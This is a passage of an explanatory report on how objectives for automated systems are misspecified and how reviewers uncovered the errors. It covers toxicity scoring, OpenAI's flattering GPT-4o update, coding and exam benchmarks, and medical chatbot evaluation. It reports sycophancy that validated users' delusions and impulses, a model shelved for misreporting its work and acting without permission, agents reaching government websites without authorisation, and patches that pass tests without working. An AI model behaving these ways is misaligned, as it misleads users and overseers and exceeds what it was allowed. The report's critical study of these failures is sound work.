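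The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists is better evidence that the score responds to rude words than that it favours white nationalists, who can state their views without swearing. It also compares accounts, while a site that deletes posts above a threshold acts on one post at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the drag queens' tweets a site would have removed.

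Other studies found the same weakness. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) looked at comments on which Perspective and the study's participants disagreed. Profanity appeared in 82% of the comments that Perspective scored too high, while attacks on people's identity were the largest group, at 39%, among those it scored too low. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) tested Perspective on German-language posts and gives examples of a Holocaust denial post that it did not rate as toxic and a statement condemning the Holocaust that it scored very high. The label does not explain all of these errors, because ordinary participants recognised many of the attacks that the model missed.

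Perspective's objective is still defensible for some sites. A newspaper with comments open to everyone may want to know how a typical stranger will react, and many strangers would leave a discussion full of "bitch". In a conversation among drag queens, even an accurate prediction of strangers' reactions can be the wrong basis for removing a post.

Outsiders could find these errors because anyone could submit a sentence to Perspective and read its score. The researchers who studied the US health programme score needed patient records, but InternetLab needed only public tweets and an understanding of what they meant.

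### Language models after Perspective

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. The closure also affects researchers who used the scores to measure toxicity, including in evaluations of language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for them.

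Many platforms are replacing such classifiers with large language models that apply a written policy to each post. This could remove part of the problem, because a policy can state that friends may use a slur affectionately. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, with Perspective as a baseline. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper by members of communities that have reclaimed those words. At least five community members had judged each post, and they considered the slur reclaimed rather than derogatory in about 59% of the posts.

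Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often a system and the community's majority agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

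These results show that the error can persist when the technology changes, but they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The test used older models, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard received only the text. Some of the disagreement may come from that missing assumption rather than from misunderstanding the words.

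Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and another general-purpose model. Google's ShieldGemma improved a great deal when the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from a general drop in its estimates. The researchers could not do the same with WildGuard or another moderation system, LlamaGuard 3, because their policies were fixed.

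Chance and Chang conclude that platforms should have people review posts whose meaning depends on the speaker, and should involve the affected communities in setting policy. Human review would not produce a single right answer either, since the community members who rated the 300 posts often disagreed.

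## The GPT-4o update that testers said felt wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on how users reacted to its individual answers, much as Perspective's labels recorded how strangers reacted to a single comment. The resulting update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time, flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the launch that something felt slightly off.

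Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. In its main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details from their New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

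### How several reward signals shape a chatbot

OpenAI first trains a model on text and then on examples of ideal answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In simplified form, the total reward is

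*R* = Σ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the score from one signal and *w*ₖ is its weight. OpenAI has not published its real formula or weights.

After the update, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The table gives invented scores for two possible answers.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
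| Users' approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval has no weight | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total if approval has 25% of the weight | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total if approval has 50% of the weight | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than 37.5% of the weight. Suppose two teams each propose moving 25% of the weight to approval. Either change would look harmless by itself, but together they would train the model to flatter.

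The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably made the problem worse. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

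A click is a proxy for whether an answer helped someone, but it records only how they felt at that moment. Facebook's engagement weights similarly counted comments without regard to their effect on people. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also matters who rates the answers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan, for example, usually hopes to hear that it is good.

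### The evidence before launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, also looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour.

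OpenAI could have predicted that good A/B test results would not show whether thumbs-up clicks were the right thing to train on. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should get more of them in an A/B test, even if clicks were a poor training target. The held-out tests of the hospital models had the same limitation.

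None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. The lack of a sycophancy test was surprising because Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

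### What the testers flagged

OpenAI informally calls its hands-on tests "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a long time talking to each new model. They specialize in how ChatGPT should behave, not in psychology or medicine, so they only partly fit the definition of a domain expert.

According to OpenAI, some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for a while.

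A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but didn't record it as a test result. OpenAI may also have played the warning down, or employees may have remembered it months later as clearer than it was. Neither account reports that testers predicted harm to vulnerable users or asked the company to cancel the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* therefore goes too far in reporting that the team warned against the release. The headline of Cointelegraph's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released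 overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) is also too strong, because OpenAI considered the testers' doubts and overruled them.

### Why the numbers decided

OpenAI describes the decision whether to launch the GPT-4o update as a choice between positive test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it, and now calls this the wrong decision.

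Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, nearly all of which looked strong here, and notes that researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores. He adds that models often feel odd, and that it is hard to tell whether the problem is the model or one's own impression. The programmer Simon Willison is less forgiving. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which has the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over its testers.

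OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Lambert reports that the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies aren't thinking about retention at all. Both accounts may be right, since the people who train a model's personality may not be the ones who choose which version to release.

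OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining immediately, and by Sunday the company agreed with them. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The complaints are consistent with the A/B results. Most people may like individual flattering answers while a vocal minority finds the pattern absurd. An average over all users would hide that minority.

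### What OpenAI promised and what it restored

OpenAI promised to formally approve each model's behaviour before launch and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release. It committed to stopping releases on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish better notes on each update. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

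OpenAI quickly rolled the update back, but only to a version from late March, called GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. It isn't publicly known whether testers had also objected to GG. If they hadn't, they missed a milder form of the same fault.

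Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The HH update was live for only a few days, so these cases are evidence about a longer period of sycophantic behaviour, not about HH. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users in March, before HH existed.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o stayed available for months. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew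 it on 13 February 2026.

### What the clinicians did

A model designer can notice that an answer is too flattering but may not know how it could affect someone who is ill. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated models' responses, and advised on OpenAI's general approach. OpenAI used guides describing good and bad responses to train the model and track its performance. Outside experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies.

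Clinicians then compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and older models. The table shows their results and those of automated tests, which compared the update with the August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Responses clinicians reviewed | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Automated score, August | Automated score, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
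| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores are the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's guides. In the first row, non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a much larger improvement than the clinicians saw. The two columns compare the new model with different older models, so they aren't directly comparable. The automated tests may also favour the new model because they grade it against guides that OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for both tests, so neither shows how often the model fails in ordinary use.

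Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. The strength of that agreement depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, which OpenAI did not publish. If each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. In either case, one clinician's judgment of a single response is weak evidence.

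The April evaluations had left out emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, and OpenAI later added both to its standard tests for future models. A team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but the team's director, Nina Vasan, said it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### How OpenAI measures sycophancy now

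OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for that model, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. OpenAI scored replies to a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, according to passages quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

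*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes this but warns that training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice. A score on fixed messages would not rule that out, because graders can count only the flattery they recognise. Factual questions are easier to test because the Model Spec requires the same facts however a user phrases the question, while there is no such standard for whether someone's business idea is brilliant.

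By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing whole conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with simulated users who talk at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance and adapt their messages to the model's answers. OpenAI measured the share of all the model's replies that broke no policy, instead of judging only the last one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas. These tests address the weakness Vasan had identified, but they measure sycophancy only indirectly, because a model can flatter someone without making them dependent.

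### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing because the model was not always honest about what it had done and carried on with tasks without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quote similar explanations from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems.

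OpenAI therefore kept part of its promise, since deception was one of the behaviours it had said could stop a launch. It is less clear that the company now trusts impressions, because GPT-6.1 Astra had also done badly on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want). The test results matched the researchers' concerns this time, whereas in April 2025 the two had conflicted. OpenAI was also under pressure to slow down after its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

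### How often such impressions are wrong

The testers were right about HH, but people remember warnings that come true and tend to forget the others. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault that doesn't show up in the numbers, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5. If they also feel uneasy about 30 of the 95 sound updates, only 4 of their 34 warnings (12%) are correct. If they feel uneasy about just 5 of the sound updates, 4 of their 9 warnings (44%) are correct.

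Nobody outside OpenAI can say which figure is more accurate, and the company may not know either unless it recorded doubts about updates that turned out well. Even a full record would be short, because GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year. Lambert's remark that odd-feeling models are common suggests false alarms are frequent.

A 12% chance of a serious fault, compared with the usual 5%, would be a poor reason to cancel an update but could easily justify a few days of extra tests. The employees' version of the complaint was specific enough to test. OpenAI could have given HH and the previous model a few hundred bad plans and false beliefs and counted how often each model praised them.

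The extra test would have needed to measure more than which model people preferred. When some users complained that GPT-5 was a step back from GPT-4o, the data-labelling company Surge AI checked their impression in a double-blind test with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Blinding helps keep a model's reputation from influencing the result. But if OpenAI had only asked blinded evaluators which model they preferred, the evaluators might have chosen HH, as the users in its A/B tests did.

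## Specialists who checked what AI benchmarks reward

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly because it had no test for flattery. Even when a test exists, it can reward the wrong thing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies use benchmarks to compare models, and they can use the same kind of automatic scoring as a reward signal in training. The scoring rule is then an objective, and it can be misspecified.

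Some scoring errors are easy to find without knowing the field. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2025 paper that found that τ-bench, a test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successes. An engineer can find that error by submitting an empty response, but it usually takes a specialist to see that working code is unfit to use or that the official answer to a chemistry question is wrong.

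### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests that came with the original human solution. In a real project, a maintainer also reads each patch before merging it into the shared code. Maintainers want code that works and that they can maintain afterwards.

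METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automated test results with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original authors had spent on the tasks.

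Four patches is a very small sample. If maintainers would merge half of all patches that pass the tests, they would reject all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not maintainers of either project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed both problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch.) METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers worked in their usual software, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give their main reason if they requested changes.

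### The control with human code

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of them. Since every one of these patches had once been good enough, the refusals probably reflect differences between maintainers, changed standards and the artificial setting. METR therefore divided each model's result by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

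Suppose 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 34% of all its patches. Adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions raises the acceptance rate to 50%, which shrinks the gap between the two rates from 26 percentage points to 10. Across the five real models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after this adjustment.

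The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down a good AI patch as often as a good human one. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and that would make the models look worse than they should. But METR got a similar result with a looser standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

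Some refusals concerned style or a project's conventions, which a maintainer could normally sort out with a comment. In more serious cases, the patch had broken other code or had not solved the problem, and the tests had missed these faults too. The tests also did not reveal that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

The choice of standard greatly affects forecasts. METR often describes a model by the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

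These results don't show that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR also thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the complaints. The study includes no models from after late 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that newer models appear to speed up experienced developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed them down.

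### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI hired professional software developers to screen the tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, for tests that could reject correct solutions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one test that required a warning with exact wording, although the problem description never mentioned a warning. The project's developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

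The screening for overly strict tests seems to have worked. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem, though METR had not chosen these patches at random. But such screening does little to find tests that are too lenient. Similarly, the doctors who corrected the liver score's cancer estimates did not change its five-year limit.

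Both errors have the same cause. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. The tests can leave a lot out because a colleague will also read the code.

Newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' judgement in the score. Maintainers designed the grading criteria for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current version has 132 tasks and combines tests with criteria that a language model applies. A patch that fails any "blocking" check scores zero.

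### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The questions have short or multiple-choice answers, so a program can compare a model's answer with the official one. The exam is meant to measure expert knowledge, but it rewards agreement with the official answers.

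FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own agent. It then audited the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of these questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse had some stake in this result, because its agent lost marks whenever it contradicted the key, but it based its objections on published papers that other people could read.

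The exam's organisers ran their own checks and reported lower figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The figures differ partly because the checks covered different subjects and partly because they counted disagreement differently.

| Who checked | Subjects | Share of answers in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% |
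| Organisers, if one dissenting reviewer is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Organisers, after review by several experts | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| Organisers, final estimate for the public questions | All | 15.4% |

The organisers argue that one reviewer is too few. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept needed to confirm the answer. Some questions also draw on their authors' own experiments, which nobody can look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers had looked for evidence that an answer was true without qualification.

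These are good reasons not to trust a lone dissenter, but a majority can also be wrong. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers. At least one will object to 14% of sound answers, while a majority will object to fewer than 1%. Now suppose an answer is wrong, but only someone who knows an obscure paper can tell, so each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing. At least one will notice 78% of such errors, but a majority will notice only 35%. Letting the reviewers discuss the question helps in both cases, because the one who knows the paper can show it to the others.

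In the forum discussion of the audit, one commenter wrote that nobody had ever found a snakefly, a predatory insect, in New Zealand, so there could be no record of what it ate there. Another replied that, according to an encyclopedia of insects, people had introduced snakeflies to the country more than a century ago, but the insects hadn't become established.

### A rule that favoured wrong answers

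The organisers wanted questions that the best models could not answer. Contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

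A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If *q* is the share of attempted questions with a wrong official answer, *s* is the share of all attempts that pass the filter, and every question with a wrong answer passes, then

share of wrong answers after the filter = *q* / *s*

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed, so *s* was about 0.19. If authors had made mistakes in only 3% of attempts, about 16% of the questions that passed would have had wrong answers. This is a rough illustration, since one question could account for several attempts and the organisers later rejected most of the 13,000. But it shows that careful, honest authors could still have produced an error rate like the one the organisers found.

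Expert review came after the filter and could have removed these errors. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full, because many questions were too specialised. The organisers later paid people to report errors, and removed or revised types of question that their first audit had found unreliable.

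### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, used outside specialists and repeated attempts by several AI models, and its own experts made the final decisions. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repaired or uncertain question didn't necessarily have a wrong answer, because the team also corrected ambiguous wording, notation and explanations, and marked a question as uncertain if it lacked the expertise to settle it.

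Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. This suggests that the old key had counted many correct answers as wrong. However, Zhai and colleagues had used models' answers to help decide which questions needed attention and to propose repairs. Mistakes that models commonly make could therefore have influenced the new key and produced some of the gain.

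The exam's makers have since issued a refined set called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, and a language model checks whether each answer matches the key. Using fewer questions makes scores only slightly less precise. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin of error from sampling rises from about 1.8 percentage points with 2,500 questions to 2.8 with 1,000. But if 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that knew every true answer could score only about 85%, even with more questions of the same quality.

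### Criteria written by physicians

Medical advice rarely has a single correct answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues describe in *HealthBench* (2025), therefore grades replies against written criteria. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the next reply in each of them. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a good reply should include and negative for something it should avoid. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and

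score = points earned / total positive points available

Having physicians write the criteria corrects several faults of earlier objectives. ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs-up knew whether they liked an answer but often couldn't tell whether it was medically sound. Perspective's raters saw one comment without its context, while the physicians saw the conversation. The physicians' criteria are also public, so other doctors can object to specific ones.

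HealthBench's scoring method has weaknesses. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, which is presumably why Artificial Analysis adjusts the scores for length. HealthBench also has a single judge, made by one of the companies whose models it is used to compare. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for some of its other tests, to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family.

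OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, the judge for HealthBench, on replies that several physicians had also assessed. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of 1 on macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the replies that meet a criterion and those that don't. In five of HealthBench's seven themes, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician agreed with the others.

That is good evidence that the automatic grader can replace a typical physician for this task. It also means that the physicians often disagreed. If two graders are each right with probability *a* and make their mistakes independently, then they agree with probability

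*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Suppose physicians agree on 75% of verdicts, close to the rate OpenAI later found among clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Each physician would then be right about 85% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with any one physician only about 85% of the time, and a grader that had learned the physicians' shared habits, including their mistakes, could agree more often. Agreement with physicians therefore can't show whether a grader is more accurate than they are. The 85% estimate also assumes that every verdict has a right answer, which is doubtful where physicians disagree about what good care is.

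### Testing ChatGPT on emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Physicians at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York then tested whether it told people to seek care quickly enough (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They presented 60 cases written by clinicians in 16 versions each. In some versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 replies with physicians' judgements of how urgent each case was.

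In cases that physicians considered emergencies, 52% of ChatGPT Health's replies recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or with early signs of respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

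OpenAI said it welcomed independent research and was continually improving the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection has some merit, because in a real conversation the chatbot can ask questions and the user can add details, so one reply to a prepared case may understate how well the chatbot does. The 960 replies also came from only 60 cases, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the physicians chose. But a person who is short of breath may not stay for a long conversation, and it is quite realistic for a relative to play down the symptoms.

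One of HealthBench's seven themes is whether a model refers people to emergency care when they need it. An average score can still hide a dangerous reply, as an invented set of criteria shows for two replies to someone with symptoms of ketoacidosis.

| Criterion | Points | Thorough reply that advises seeing a doctor tomorrow | Short reply that advises going to hospital now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
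| Explains the likely cause | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms to watch for | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score | | 60% | 56% |

Every criterion is sensible, and the physicians gave the most important one the most points, but the more dangerous reply still scores higher. A company that trained a model on this score would reward thorough replies that send people to hospital too late. The physicians could add a large penalty for advising delay, or use a blocking check, like those in FrontierCode, that would give the thorough reply zero.

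This kind of check works well when experts agree on what is unacceptable, as they would for ketoacidosis. In a borderline case, one physician might send the patient to hospital and another might reasonably suggest an appointment the next day. The same reply would then score zero or close to full marks, depending on which physician wrote the criteria.

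## Which review practices brought the errors to light

The table compares the nine cases. The liver score and Upstart's model have two rows each, one for each error that people found.

| Case | Who noticed | What they looked at | Access | Power to force a change | From first warning to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health programme score | A physician, an economist and colleagues | Illness among patients with equal scores | Scores, inputs and patient records | None | No confirmed correction after four years |
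| Sepsis alert | Physicians and researchers at a hospital using it | Whether alerts came before treatment | Their hospital's scores and records | None over Epic | 14 months |
| Liver score: five-year limit | Patients | A description of the objective | No patient data | None | Still in force after ten years |
| Liver score: cancer estimates | Liver doctors | Who was getting offers | Full | Could reject the estimates | Almost three years |
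| JPMorgan's risk model | The bank's model reviewers, in part | The manual spreadsheet process | Full | Could refuse approval | About four months |
| Upstart: college test scores | Student-loan and civil rights groups | Price quotes and education research | Public website | Could threaten a lawsuit | About a year |
| Upstart: approval gap | An independent monitor | Approval rates and alternative models | Model information and loan data | None | No agreed correction after three years |
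| Facebook's ranking formula | Publishers, political parties and employees | Comments and shares | Their own pages, or internal data | Could only propose changes | About three years for the angry reaction |
| Toxicity scores | Users and outside researchers | Scores for single sentences and tweets | Public tool | None | Up to three years for identity terms |
| GPT-4o update | Hands-on testers | Long conversations | The unreleased model | None, and managers overruled them | Days after launch |
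| AI benchmarks | Software maintainers, scientists and physicians | Single patches and answers | Public tasks and answers | None over most benchmarks | About a year for Humanity's Last Exam |

Some of these people found the error by comparing predictions with a different outcome from the one the developer used, such as illness instead of spending. Others read individual cases, such as a comment thread, a tweet or a patch. None found it by comparing predictions with the developer's own label. Both of the methods that worked usually depend on knowing the field, because the reviewer has to know which other outcome matters or why a particular answer is wrong.

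Reviewers needed access to data more to prove an error than to notice it. The patients who objected to the liver score's five-year limit had no data, and nine years passed before researchers measured how the score affected young patients. Anyone could request loan quotes from Upstart's website, but a monitor needed the company's loan data to measure the gap in approvals.

Only the liver doctors and JPMorgan's reviewers could block a model themselves, and only the doctors did. Most of the others lacked the standing that banking regulators include in "effective challenge", which helps to explain why they waited so long. The doctors and the bank's reviewers both had that standing, but the doctors were looking at scores that contradicted their experience of patients, while the reviewers were looking at a result that their colleagues wanted and that fitted what they already believed.

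Corrections also tended to come sooner when they didn't change the objective. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated survival for cancer patients but kept the five-year limit, and Upstart replaced its college groups but kept its rule against losing accuracy. A new objective usually leaves someone worse off. Counting survival beyond five years would move livers from older patients to younger ones, and a loan model with a smaller racial gap might reduce investors' profits. These losses may explain the delays better than technical difficulty does. Epic is an exception, since it replaced its definition of sepsis fairly quickly, though it says it had started before the critical study appeared. OpenAI was faster still because it could go back to an earlier version.

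Nine cases can only suggest such patterns, so it helps to compare them with research on how people choose and check objectives.

### How data scientists choose what to predict

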